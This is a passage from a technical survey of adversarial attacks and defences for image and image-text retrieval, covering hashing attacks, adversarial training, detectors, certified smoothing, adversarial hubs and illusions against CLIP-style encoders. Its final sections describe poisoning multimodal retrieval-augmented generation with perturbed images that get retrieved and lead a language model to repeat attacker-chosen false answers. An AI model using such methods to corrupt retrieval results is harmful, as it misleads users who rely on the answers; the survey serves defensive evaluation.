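SAAT gives uneven protection against targeted attacks. It lowered the average t-MAP of the strongest targeted attack from 73% to 40% on NUS-WIDE and from 57% to 37% on MS-COCO. On FLICKR-25K, the t-MAP fell only from 89% to 75%, which is above the 73% mAP of genuine queries on the defended network. Much of that 75% may reflect photographs with several labels rather than the attack, but a defended engine that returns the attacker's category this reliably offers little protection.

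### Testing a defence with a better attack

A defence can look strong because the test attack is weak. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* introduced the Pharos-guided attack to measure defences more reliably. The attack pushes the query away from the centre code, called the pharos code in the paper, and concentrates on the bits that still match.

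For each bit, let u be the network's output multiplied by the centre code's value. It is near 1 if the bit still matches and near −1 if the bit has firmly flipped. Any bit with u above −0.8 gets the weight u + 1.6, so an untouched bit at u = 1 has weight 2.6 and a flipped one at u = −0.5 has weight 1.1. Bits with u at or below −0.8 get no weight, so the attack optimises the perturbation only for the others.

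The table shows how this affected 32-bit networks trained with ATRDH. SDHA is an earlier attack that pushes a query away from all its related images.

| Collection | Unaltered queries | HAG | SDHA | Pharos-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 73.34% | 45.58% | 40.68% | 33.80% |
| NUS-WIDE | 65.90% | 47.46% | 47.16% | 42.22% |
| MS-COCO | 50.87% | 27.49% | 27.75% | 21.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.74% | 16.51% | 20.75% | 13.48% |

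On CIFAR-10, a random ranking would score about 10%, so ATRDH left the search only slightly better than chance. On the other three collections, the new attack lowered the score 5 to 7 points below the best earlier one. Nearly all of this difference came from the centre code, since removing the extra weights on unflipped bits raised the scores by at most 0.9 points.

The number of attack steps also affects how robust a defence appears. On FLICKR-25K, HAG reduced the ATRDH network's mAP to 52.42% after 20 PGD steps and to 45.58% after its usual 2,000. The Pharos-guided attack reduced it to 33.80% in 100 steps, which took 0.04 seconds per image. A test that used only 20 steps of HAG would therefore have overstated the network's mAP under attack by almost 19 points.

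The Pharos-guided tests covered ATRDH but not CgAT or SAAT. The CgAT and SAAT papers had already tested those defences against centre-code attacks, and the ATRDH results suggest that the extra weights would lower their scores only a little further. Results were less encouraging in a small appendix experiment that attacked a network trained on NUS-WIDE with essentially the same objective as CgAT.

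| Training | Queries | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATRDH | Unaltered | 66.42% | 65.90% | 68.69% |
| ATRDH | Pharos-guided attack | 37.48% | 42.22% | 39.54% |
| Centre code | Unaltered | 70.51% | 68.50% | 62.34% |
| Centre code | Pharos-guided attack | 26.72% | 37.70% | 49.70% |

Training on the centre code beat ATRDH under attack only with 64-bit codes, and at that length it did worse on unaltered queries. CgAT and SAAT, by contrast, report a large, consistent advantage over ATRDH. The three papers differ in their networks and training details, which evidently matter about as much as the choice of objective.

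All four papers also share an author, Xunguang Wang, who led the work on ATRDH, CgAT and the Pharos-guided attack. To his credit, he published an attack that lowered the scores of his own defence. Still, a test by researchers who built none of these methods would be more convincing.

In these tests, the attacker knew the defended network's parameters. For adversarial training, that is close to complete knowledge, because the defence adds no filter or detector for the attacker to get around. The tests may not have found the worst perturbation, and the early tests of ATRDH clearly did not. The tests also used the same perturbation budget as the training, so they don't show how the networks cope with larger perturbations.

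### Training a ranking without collapsing it

Networks with real-valued descriptors often learn from triplets made up of a query q, a picture p that should match it and a picture n that should not. The usual triplet loss is

max(0, β + d(q,p) − d(q,n)),

where d is the distance between descriptors and β is a margin, often 0.2. When Zhou and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training to this loss, the perturbed triplets were so difficult that the network collapsed.

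A network that can't yet separate the perturbed pictures can reduce its loss by collapsing, which means giving every picture nearly the same descriptor. Suppose the perturbations put the matching picture at a distance of 1.0 and the wrong one at 0.3. The loss is then 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.9. If all descriptors are identical, both distances are zero and the loss falls to 0.2.

Their first defence, the embedding-shifted triplet, avoids the collapse. It replaces each of the three pictures with the version whose descriptor has moved furthest from its original position, and trains the network on those versions. Any attack on a ranking must move a descriptor, so a network that limits this movement should resist many kinds of attack.

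This training is slow and inaccurate because the descriptors can move in any direction. If the wrong picture's descriptor lands on the far side of the query, the gradient may push it towards the group of pictures it should be far from. Some difficult triplets also become easy by accident, so their loss is zero and the network learns nothing from them.

The second defence, the anti-collapse triplet, controls the direction. It leaves the query unaltered and perturbs the other two pictures to bring their descriptors together:

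minimise ‖f(p + r_p) − f(n + r_n)‖, with both perturbations within the budget.

The network then learns to separate the two descriptors with the ordinary triplet loss. If the perturbation fully succeeds, the descriptors coincide, so d(q,p) equals d(q,n) and the loss equals the margin of 0.2. The triplet is then moderately difficult, and the network cannot lower its loss by collapsing.

Zhou and colleagues devised the Empirical Robustness Score to compare the defences. It covers nine white-box attacks, including promotion, demotion, targeted mismatch and a simple push away from the original descriptor. The push gives two results, the distance the descriptor moves and Recall@1, while each of the others gives one. The score is the average of these ten results, each converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

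| Collection | Defence | Recall@1, unaltered | Recall@1 after a push | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 87.6% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Embedding-shifted | 78.6% | 57.2% | 36.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Anti-collapse | 79.4% | 58.5% | 67.7 |
| Birds | None | 53.9% | 0.0% | 3.8 |
| Birds | Embedding-shifted | 8.5% | 1.4% | 5.3 |
| Birds | Anti-collapse | 27.5% | 11.1% | 33.9 |
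| Cars | None | 62.5% | 0.0% | 3.6 |
| Cars | Embedding-shifted | 30.7% | 2.9% | 7.3 |
| Cars | Anti-collapse | 43.4% | 16.3% | 38.6 |
| Products | None | 62.9% | 0.0% | 4.0 |
| Products | Embedding-shifted | 46.0% | 9.6% | 31.7 |
| Products | Anti-collapse | 47.5% | 21.2% | 50.8 |

The anti-collapse triplet is better in every row, but it makes ordinary searches on photographs much less accurate. On birds, it halves Recall@1 for unattacked queries and still finds a correct first result for only one attacked query in nine. The losses are among the largest in the bird and car tests, which used species and car models absent from training, as a real search engine would also encounter.

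Much of the improvement comes from a simpler change, leaving the query unperturbed. When Zhou and colleagues made only this change to the first defence, its robustness score on products rose from 31.7 to 47.2, compared with 50.8 for the anti-collapse triplet. On each of the five collections they tested, this change alone provided between 60% and 82% of the triplet's gain over the first defence.

The robustness score can also make a defence look more useful than it is. On products, the demotion attack moved a picture from the top 1% of the list to 10.5% of the way down with the defence, compared with 99.3% without it. The defended result scores 89.5 out of 100. In a list of 60,000 products, however, 10.5% is about place 6,300, which is low enough for a seller who wants to hide a rival's product. In the strictest test in the set, which checks whether the original first result stays in the first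 four, the defended network succeeded in only 15.3% of cases on products.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a network that resists simple white-box attacks should also resist black-box or universal attacks, which are harder to carry out. That is reasonable if the white-box attacks are strong, but theirs used only 32 PGD steps. HAG improved a lot with more steps on hashing networks, so more steps might lower the scores here.

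Zhou and Patel's *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (2022) introduces a further refinement called hardness manipulation, which perturbs a training triplet only until it reaches a chosen level of difficulty. This can keep triplets difficult enough to be useful but not so difficult that the network collapses.

### Tracing an edited picture to its original

Defending an engine with adversarial training is easier when the engine only has to find another copy of the same picture. In *ARIA*, Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) study image attribution, which matches a picture found online with a trusted original so that viewers can see its source and any changes.

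The defences cover two kinds of system. One finds the original of an edited picture, then passes both to a second network that compares them, so an attacker tries to prevent a match. The other is designed not to match an edited picture to its original, and an attacker tries to cause a match so that a forgery is linked to the original's history.

The training needs no labels, because a picture and an altered copy of itself form a matching pair. If s_ij is the similarity between picture i and its copy j, the loss for that pair is

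−log( exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ exp(s_ik/τ) ),

where the sum covers every other picture k in the batch and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The loss is small when the copy is much more similar to picture i than anything else is. Li and colleagues add the inner maximisation by perturbing all the pictures in the batch with up to three PGD steps before each update. This about doubles the training time.

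On manipulated pictures, the defended system's recall was 91.6% without an attack and 85.1% under attack, compared with 80.1% and 0.0% for an earlier system. The defended system's results are far better than those for category or product search. But the comparison is between two whole systems, so it doesn't show that adversarial training itself raised accuracy on unattacked pictures.

The second network places each pair in one of three groups (the same picture, an edited version or a different picture) and marks the edited areas on a 7-by-7 grid. It needs its own defence because an attacker can leave the match intact and still make this network classify an edited picture as unedited or mark the wrong area. Li and colleagues therefore train it on perturbed queries too, with a loss that covers both the group and the grid.

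They assume that the attacker knows everything about the system. This is sensible because one industry standard for recording a picture's history recommends computing the picture's fingerprint on the user's device, where an attacker can extract the network that computes it. Their attacks account for the engine's resizing, and they save each perturbed picture as a JPEG file before testing it, as a real attacker would have to.

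The test is too easy in one respect, though. JPEG compression removes fine detail and can weaken a perturbation, but Li and colleagues use standard attacks that don't account for it. They justify this choice on the grounds that such attacks already reduce many scores to zero. That is reason enough for an undefended network, but an attack designed to survive compression might push the defended one below 85.1%.

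### Filtering and detection

Resizing and blurring take much less computation than retraining a network, and shrinking an image greatly weakens attacks such as PIRE that aren't designed to withstand it. But an attacker who knows about the resizing can include it in the gradient calculation, as the attribution attacks did.

Blurring has the same weakness, because the attacker can optimise the perturbation as it will look after the blur.

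Filters still make attacks somewhat harder, because they remove some of the fine detail that a perturbation could use. But a filter's score against an unprepared attacker is weak evidence of how well it works against one who has tried a few image sizes.

A detector looks for signs of an attack without changing the image. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (2023) combines Hamming distance, quantization loss and denoising as criteria for hash codes. It reports detection rates 2% to 23% better on four datasets.

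Quantization loss is the gap between a network's outputs and the +1 or −1 values they round to. Training keeps this gap small for ordinary pictures, but an attack that stops as soon as a bit flips may leave outputs near zero, where the gap is large. Light denoising can also reveal a perturbation, because it should barely change an ordinary picture's code but may flip bits back in a perturbed one.

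An attacker who knows these criteria can add them to the loss. The Pharos-guided attack already has a setting for how far to push each bit past zero. At its usual value of −0.8, each flipped bit has a squared gap of 0.04 from −1, and a value of −0.95 would reduce this to 0.0025. The attacker can also require the code to stay the same after denoising, as other attacks do for resizing.

Each added check leaves fewer perturbations that work, so a combination of checks should be harder to evade than any one alone. The measured improvement depends on the attack used in the test. Operators need to know the detection rate against a perturbation optimised to pass all three checks, at a threshold that rejects few legitimate queries.

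### Guaranteeing the first result

Certified retrieval guarantees mathematically that no perturbation below a certain size can change a result, whatever the attacker knows. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) does this for the first result of a nearest-neighbour search by smoothing the network's descriptors.

A simple version shows how smoothing works. The engine adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the query and averages their descriptors. Because each descriptor has length 1, changing the picture by a total Euclidean distance r can move this average by at most about 0.8 r/σ. Let a be the distance to the correct match and b the distance to the nearest wrong one. The correct match is certain to stay first as long as

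r < σ (b − a) / 1.6.

With σ = 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 and a gap of 0.4 between the two distances, the guarantee covers changes up to r = 0.0625. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 8 of the 255 steps gives r ≈ 12.2. A more careful analysis can improve on this simple bound, but the bound would have to be nearly 200 times larger to cover that change.

More noise increases the guaranteed distance, but it also hides detail that distinguishes pictures, so the gap between a and b shrinks. Averaging many noisy copies also multiplies the computation each search needs. A guarantee for the first result doesn't cover the others, so a seller might still promote or demote a product further down the page. This is the only one of these defences whose protection a better attack can't remove, but it applies to much smaller changes than the attacks usually make.

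### Perturbing a picture to make it easier to find

Image owners can use the same gradient methods to help a search engine find copies of their pictures. *Active Image Indexing* (2022) proposed active indexing, in which the owner slightly perturbs a picture before publishing it.

In product quantization, a piece of the descriptor can lie almost halfway between two list entries. Cropping or recompressing the picture can then switch that piece from one entry to the other, and the search may miss the copy. To make this less likely, the owner perturbs the pixels so that each piece moves closer to its current entry. The equivalent for a hash code is to widen each bit's margin.

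The owner must know the engine's network and its list of entries, so the method suits a platform that marks its own pictures or publishes its index. The added margin protects mainly against accidental changes. An attacker who copies the picture and has the network can compute a new perturbation that pushes the pieces back across the boundary, though it may need to be larger than before.

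## Which attack lessons carry over to joint image-text retrieval?

The attacks and defences described so far mostly concern search engines that compare images with images. An engine built on CLIP or a similar encoder also compares images with text, which changes what an attacker can alter and how close a match has to be.

People often search such an engine by typing a few words. An attacker can hide a perturbation in an image's pixels, but a changed word is easy to notice, so stored images are the more attractive target. A stored image also has to match far more varied queries. "Red car", "sports car at night" and "cheap used convertible" all have different vectors, and an attacker can't prepare for every possible phrasing separately.

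The attacker is also more likely to have a copy of the engine's encoder. Training an encoder on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs is a large undertaking, so many developers download a public one instead. Zhang, Suya and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) that a fairly small pool of encoders dominates real systems, so an attacker can often guess which kind an engine uses.

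### Why genuine matches score so low

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP and similar encoders place image vectors in one region of the space and text vectors in another, even though training pulls matching images and texts together. They call this separation the modality gap.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured it in ImageBind, an encoder that places images, text, sound and three other kinds of data in one space.

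| Pair | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| Two random images | 0.292 |
| Two random texts | 0.219 |
| A random image and a random text | 0.014 |

An image is barely more similar to its own caption than to a random other image. Text search still works because the engine compares the query only with images, and a caption is far more similar to its own image (0.311) than to a random one (0.014).

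Closely related pictures score much higher with each other than a picture does with matching text. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) found an average similarity of 0.88 between photographs and altered copies of themselves, such as blurred, compressed or mirrored versions. Two different photographs of the same object would probably score lower, but a picture with a similarity of 0.35 to the query would still be unlikely to rank high when the query is a picture, even though the same score could put it first when the query is text.

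Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues argue that each untrained network confines its outputs to a narrow cone, and that the contrastive loss then keeps the two cones apart during training. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) concludes that contrastive training is enough to create a gap, because one still appeared in a simulation that removed the suspected starting conditions. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, such as too little training and mismatched pairs, and notes that two methods for narrowing the gap in a trained encoder could make the encoder less accurate. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in many CLIP-style encoders.

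### Attacks on cross-modal hashing

Researchers attacked image-text search systems before CLIP appeared. The systems they attacked used cross-modal hashing, in which one network turns images into hash codes and another turns texts into codes of the same length, so the system can compare them by Hamming distance.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Modal Learning with Adversarial Samples*, perturbed a picture so that it retrieved the wrong texts. Let Γ be half the inner product of the perturbed picture's outputs and those of a text. The attack adds up these penalties:

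- log(1 + e^Γ) for each related text, which shrinks as the two sets of outputs come to disagree,
- log(1 + e^(−Γ)) for each unrelated text, which shrinks as they come to agree.

A second set of penalties does the opposite for pictures, keeping the perturbed picture's code close to those of related pictures and away from those of unrelated ones. An operator who checks a suspicious upload with an ordinary picture search would see nothing wrong.

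The table gives mAP in percent for 32-bit codes, before the attack and after 500 steps. DCMH and SSAH are cross-modal hashing networks.

| Network | Collection | Image query, before | Image query, after | Text query, before | Text query, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCMH | MIRFlickr-25K | 74.9 | 52.1 | 79.7 | 56.1 |
| SSAH | MIRFlickr-25K | 80.5 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 58.9 |
| DCMH | NUS-WIDE | 60.7 | 45.7 | 61.4 | 37.1 |
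| SSAH | NUS-WIDE | 66.0 | 46.0 | 67.7 | 35.1 |

The columns for text queries are weak evidence of what a person could do by typing into a search box. These networks represent a text as a list with one entry for each word in a vocabulary of 1,000 or 1,386 words. Li, Deng and colleagues added small fractions to the entries, and nobody can type a fraction of a word. Only an attacker who can change the data inside the system could use this part of the attack.

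The image results are more realistic, though the damage is smaller than HAG caused in picture search on a version of the same Flickr collection. The experiments differ in many ways, but the damage is probably smaller partly because the attack had to keep picture search working. Without that requirement, the attack on SSAH did more harm to image-text search, but the mAP for picture search with perturbed queries fell from 67.4% to 42.0%, which would have been easy to spot. With the requirement, the attack could disrupt image-text search and largely spare picture search, which isn't possible in an engine that holds only pictures.

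Later attacks aim for a chosen result. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Attacks on Deep Cross-Modal Hashing* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a manuscript submitted to a journal, compares several of them on searches that use an image to find text. On MS-COCO, with 32-bit codes from a network called CPAH, unaltered queries had an mAP of 40.9%. DHTA, the attack that aims for a majority-vote anchor code, reached a t-MAP of 64.9%, although Bai and colleagues designed it for picture search. Attacks designed for image-text hashing reached 71.2% to 73.9%. As in picture search, a perturbed query can therefore score higher than genuine ones.

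The manuscript presents its method, FACH, as a black-box attack that transfers between networks. But its surrogate model learned from 36 networks, which combined six hashing methods with six architectures, and the image-text tests attacked the same six methods. The results therefore don't measure how well the attack would work for an outsider facing a hashing method the surrogate hadn't learned from.

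### Matching the vector of a text

Tolias and colleagues made a picture of a flower return the results for a picture of a tower by matching the two descriptors. Zhang, Jha and colleagues replace the target picture with a text. They call the result an adversarial illusion, which is a picture or recording that seems unchanged to a person but has nearly the same vector as something unrelated. The attacker minimises

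1 − cos( f(x + δ), g(y) ), with no entry of δ larger than ε,

where f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder and y is the chosen text. The calculation is otherwise ordinary PGD, run for 7,500 steps.

The researchers gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a random target label, written as a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". The attack succeeded if that phrase was closer to the perturbed photograph than any other label was. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, a version of CLIP that also handles sound.

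| Label and largest change (of 255) | ImageBind, similarity | ImageBind, label ranked first | AudioCLIP, similarity | AudioCLIP, label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no change | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Target label, no change | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Target label, 1 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Target label, 4 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Target label, 16 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

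This lesson holds, and the attack is easier than before. A single-step change gives the photograph a similarity of 0.57 to the false label, about twice the 0.29 that photographs normally have to their correct labels. That is enough here because it exceeds the usual score of a genuine match. The same similarity would have been useless for the flower and the tower, because the engine could have returned completely different results.

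Choosing the closest label from a fixed list amounts to a small text search with an image as the query. Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested a search over full captions, using sounds instead of images. They ran ImageBind on AudioCaps, a collection of recordings with written descriptions. Unaltered recordings retrieved their own caption first 13% of the time, while perturbed recordings retrieved the attacker's caption first 99% of the time.

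Neither test measured whether a typed query would return an altered image. It probably would, since an image with a similarity of 0.57 to a query would easily outrank most genuine results. Direct evidence comes from experiments in which a single stored image had to be retrieved for many different queries.

### Aiming one image at the centre of many queries

In a high-dimensional space, a few items, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs arise naturally, but Zhang, Suya and colleagues found that an attacker can turn almost any picture into a much stronger hub.

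The attacker collects n sample queries and takes the average of their vectors:

c = (1/n) Σ q_i, where each q_i has length 1.

PGD then changes the picture to maximise the cosine similarity between its vector and c. For any vector v of length 1, the average similarity to the sample queries is v · c, which is largest when v points in the same direction as c. The majority vote behind the anchor code solves the same problem when v can contain only +1 and −1. However, DHTA alters a query to bring it close to a group of stored images, whereas the hub attack alters a stored image to bring it close to many queries.

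In picture search, promoting one product for many unrelated queries worked poorly, because no descriptor can be close to all of them. A short calculation shows why text queries are easier. If two sample queries have an average similarity of ρ, the highest average similarity that a single vector can have to all n of them is

s = √( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n ).

When ρ is 0, s shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds queries. ImageBind's texts all lie in the same region, which gives them a ρ of 0.219, so s never falls below √0.219, or about 0.47. Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured 0.454 for the centre of all their queries, and their perturbed images reached 0.392. That is well below the centre's score but above the 0.311 that an image typically scores with its own caption, so on average a query is closer to the hub than to the right answer.

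They tested this on 5,000 images from MS-COCO, with 25,000 captions as queries. The attacker saw 100 random captions and could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. OpenCLIP is an open-source implementation of CLIP. A ViT (vision transformer) is a network that processes an image as a series of small patches. The figures are averages over 100 hubs, each tested separately.

| Encoder | Correct image first, no hub | Correct image first, with hub | Hub first | Hub in the first ten |
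|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |

With ImageBind, one adversarial hub came first for 21,136 of the 25,000 queries. The strongest natural hub in the collection came first for 102.

Aiming at the average of the sample queries matters as much here as aiming at the centre did for hash codes. When the attacker aimed at the most central sample query instead, the hub ranked first for only 11.8% of queries. This follows from the formula, since a single text has an average similarity of only 0.219 to the others.

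So the second lesson holds, and the effect is far larger for text queries than any comparable effect in image search. Zhang, Suya and colleagues also tested hubs in a search that used bird photographs to find other bird photographs. With ImageBind, the hub came first for 5.5% of queries, even though the collection held only 200 pictures. They suggest that the modality gap explains the difference, because a hub that outscores genuine images for a text query may still score below them for an image query. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two tests used different collections.

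The 85% figure depends on the attacker knowing what people search for. When the attacker used captions of video clips instead of MS-COCO captions, the hub came first for 35.8% of queries. With descriptions of sounds it came first for 10.6%, and with text from a bird collection for 4.8%. The image collection was also small, at 5,000 images. A larger one would hold more good matches for each query, and the best of them would more often beat a hub that scores 0.392. The experiments don't show how quickly the hub's advantage would shrink, so the 85% can't be applied to a web search engine.

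A single hub also does limited damage beyond the first result. With ImageBind, the share of queries with the correct image in the first ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one image can fill only one place. One place may be enough for a spammer, but an attacker who wanted to hide the genuine results would have to upload enough hubs to fill the page.

An image that appeared for every search would soon attract attention, so a careful attacker would restrict it to one subject. Zhang, Suya and colleagues did this by averaging only the captions that contained a certain word, or only those in one cluster of similar captions. The hubs made from clusters ranked first for all of their intended queries and for 8.6% of the others. The hubs made from words were harder to notice because they ranked first for only 0.2% of other queries, but they did so for only 28.6% of the intended ones.

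The attacker built the word hubs using every caption that contained the word, so the test included no captions the attacker hadn't already seen. In a stricter test, the hubs were built from other collections and tested on MS-COCO captions about the same subject. In that test, cluster hubs came first for 72% to 97% of the intended queries. This is the most worrying result for a shopping site, where a seller would want to appear in every search for one kind of product and could guess many of the phrasings.

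Hubs can also be texts. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) study this weakness, which matters for engines that use an image to search captions or documents.

### Does a shared encoder solve the transfer problem?

In picture search, targeted attacks mostly failed on unknown networks. Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested whether illusions do better. They computed the perturbation on one encoder, with changes of up to 16 steps, and tried it on another. The table shows how often the target label came first.

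| Perturbation computed on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP, ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP encoders | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Attacks transfer almost perfectly between models whose encoders come from the same family, and not at all between families. ImageBind was built on a CLIP encoder with a ViT, while AudioCLIP started from one with a ResNet-50.

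Even within a family, whether illusions transfer depends on how much the encoders have come to differ. The AudioCLIP in the table is a version from partway through training, when it was still close to CLIP. Illusions didn't transfer to the finished version.

The last row shows that one picture can fool both model families at once. The two surrogates are themselves the targets in two of the columns, and each of the other targets is closely related to one of them. The row therefore doesn't show that the picture would fool a third family, or that using several surrogates overcomes the problem.

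In a harder test, Zhang, Suya and colleagues computed each hub on three of the four encoders and tried it on the fourth. The hub came first for 76.9% of queries on ImageBind and 76.2% on the OpenCLIP ViT, but for only 0.2% on AudioCLIP and 0.1% on the OpenCLIP ResNet-50. The last two results are surprising because the surrogates for each of those encoders included the other, and illusions had transferred easily between them. Hubs may transfer less well because a hub has to rank above every other image for thousands of queries, while an illusion only has to be closer to one label than to the others. Differences between the trained versions of the encoders could also be responsible.

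Only 3% of illusions transferred directly to Titan, an encoder that Amazon sells access to without revealing how it works. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues started from the transferred pictures and improved them by querying Titan, 42% succeeded. This took about 18,000 queries per picture on average and cost roughly a dollar. When they started from unaltered pictures, 30% succeeded. This attack requires similarity scores, so it works on an encoder that anyone can pay to use but not directly on a search page that shows only results.

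A second test used an example application from Pinecone, which sells a vector database. The application runs a version of CLIP that the attacker didn't have. Hubs computed on the OpenCLIP ViT came first for 7.5% of image queries and appeared in the first five results for 31.7%. This is at least as good as the 4.1% that the same kind of hub achieved on the encoder it was computed for, so the unknown version was probably closely related to that encoder. The application is a tutorial, and the researchers filled it with the same 200 bird photographs, so the test is better evidence about the encoder than about a service with real users.

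The third lesson holds in part. Targeted attacks still fail between unrelated encoders, and these experiments don't show that a larger mix of surrogates fixes this. But while an outsider attacking an image search engine faces a privately trained network, an engine that uses a public encoder, or a slightly adapted one, gives the attacker almost everything a white-box attack needs. Operators can't rely on the encoder being unknown unless they trained their own from scratch or changed a public one a great deal.

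### Compression and resizing

Zhang, Jha and colleagues applied JPEG compression to their illusions before encoding them, then repeated the attack with an approximation of JPEG inside the gradient calculation. The next table shows how often the target label ranked first.

| Perturbation | ImageBind, uncompressed | ImageBind, compressed | AudioCLIP, uncompressed | AudioCLIP, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
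| Ordinary | 100% | 5% | 100% | 27% |
| Prepared for JPEG | 72% | 88% | 98% | 94% |

As with resizing in picture search, an attacker who prepares for the processing recovers most of the loss.

Preparing an illusion for compression does weaken it. On ImageBind, an ordinary illusion had a similarity of 0.77 to its target before compression in this test, while the prepared one had only 0.40 after it. That would be too low to succeed in image-to-image search, but it is still well above the 0.29 of a genuine image-text match. The modality gap therefore lets the attacker lose about half the similarity and still succeed.

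Image processing weakens hubs more. Zhang, Suya and colleagues designed a hub to withstand a mixture of common changes, including compression, blurring, mirroring and shifts in colour and perspective. It ranked first for 24.6% of queries with ImageBind, compared with 85.1% for an ordinary hub on unprocessed images. A hub starts with a smaller lead over genuine images (0.392 against 0.311), so a smaller drop is enough to remove it from first place.

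The fourth lesson therefore holds for compression but is untested for resizing alone. Neither paper reports what happens when an engine shrinks a large upload to the encoder's input size, the change that most weakened attacks on picture search. Zhang, Jha and colleagues compared perturbed pictures with distorted copies of themselves. Illusions prepared only for JPEG stayed fairly close to their blurred copies (0.64, against 0.21 for ordinary illusions), so some of the protection may extend to other changes. But this similarity doesn't prove that a distorted picture is still close to the attacker's text. FACH restricts its perturbations to coarse patterns, which ought to survive shrinking better, but the manuscript doesn't test this.

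More elaborate processing can remove more of a perturbation. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) rebuilt perturbed inputs with generative models and reduced the success rate of illusions on ImageBind to almost zero. The JPEG results show why this defense also needs to be tested against an attacker who prepares for the rebuilding.

### When a model reads the retrieved image

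In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection and passes the results to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Many of these systems now store images as well as text, including pictures of whole document pages, so they don't have to extract the words first. An attacker who can add an image to the collection may be able to change the answers users get.

Such an attack has two parts, because the system has to retrieve the image and the model has to produce the wrong answer after seeing it. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) combines them in one loss,

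L = λ_R · L_R + λ_G · L_G.

L_R is small when the image's vector is close to those of the attacker's chosen queries, and L_G is small when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker starts from any page or picture, computes the changes with PGD on a set of sample queries, and adds the single resulting image to the collection. The two weights matter because both parts share the same perturbation budget. If the system retrieves the image for 80% of the queries and the model gives the wrong answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. Raising λ_R might increase the retrieval rate but lower the rate of wrong answers, so the best weights maximise the product of the two rates.

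*Vis-Poison* (2026) has a narrower aim and uses one poisoned image per question. The attacker picks a question, its correct answer and a false answer. The attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the poisoned image for that question and the model then gives the false answer. The attacker also wants the image to look natural and its automatic caption to seem harmless, in case the system checks for forged images or false statements.

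An image that targets one question only has to match one text, as an illusion does, while an image that targets many questions has to work as a hub. Single-question images require a separate upload for each question, but they can stay out of all other searches. The evidence from illusions and hubs makes it plausible that both kinds of image would be retrieved if the attacker has the encoder. That evidence doesn't show how often the model would then repeat the false answer, which Zhang, Suya and colleagues left to later work.

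A document page can also contain the user's question and a false answer in plain print, which is barely possible in ordinary picture search. If the encoder can read text, such a page may rank highly without any perturbation, and the model may repeat the false answer. A test of perturbed pages therefore needs to compare them with an unperturbed page that states the same falsehood. If the unperturbed page does nearly as well, smaller perturbation budgets and more robust encoders would do little to protect the system, and its operator would have to check who can add documents and whether their contents are true.

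## Which defences carry over to joint image-text retrieval?

Adversarial training is easier to carry over to image-text retrieval than detection, which partly relies on signs that appear only in binary codes. The training data for a hashing network doesn't specify which code a perturbed photograph of a dog should have, so Wang and colleagues had to compute a centre code to use as the target. CLIP already places the words "a photo of a dog" near such photographs, so those words can provide the target.

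### Text or the original vector as the target

According to *Navigating the Trade-off*, a review from 2025, ordinary adversarial training ruins CLIP's ability to recognise new categories because it breaks the link between pictures and texts. Mao and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023 called TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe its objective, which in the notation of centre-code training is

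min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of −log( exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_k) ) ].

Here s_k is the cosine similarity between the perturbed picture x′ and the text "A photo of a …" for class k, and y is the correct class. The sum covers every class in ImageNet. The loss is small when the picture stays much closer to the text for its correct class than to the other texts. Centre-code training also pulls a perturbed picture towards related items and away from unrelated ones, but it has to derive its target from the hash codes of other pictures.

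TeCoA's loss uses only the names of ImageNet's classes, so it doesn't protect a query such as "handmade ceramic lamp". Schlarmann and colleagues found that TeCoA lowers accuracy considerably on other collections. The loss also ignores the length of the image vector, which is harmless in a search by cosine similarity but can cause errors in a language model that takes the unscaled vector as input.

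Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses the picture's original vector as the target:

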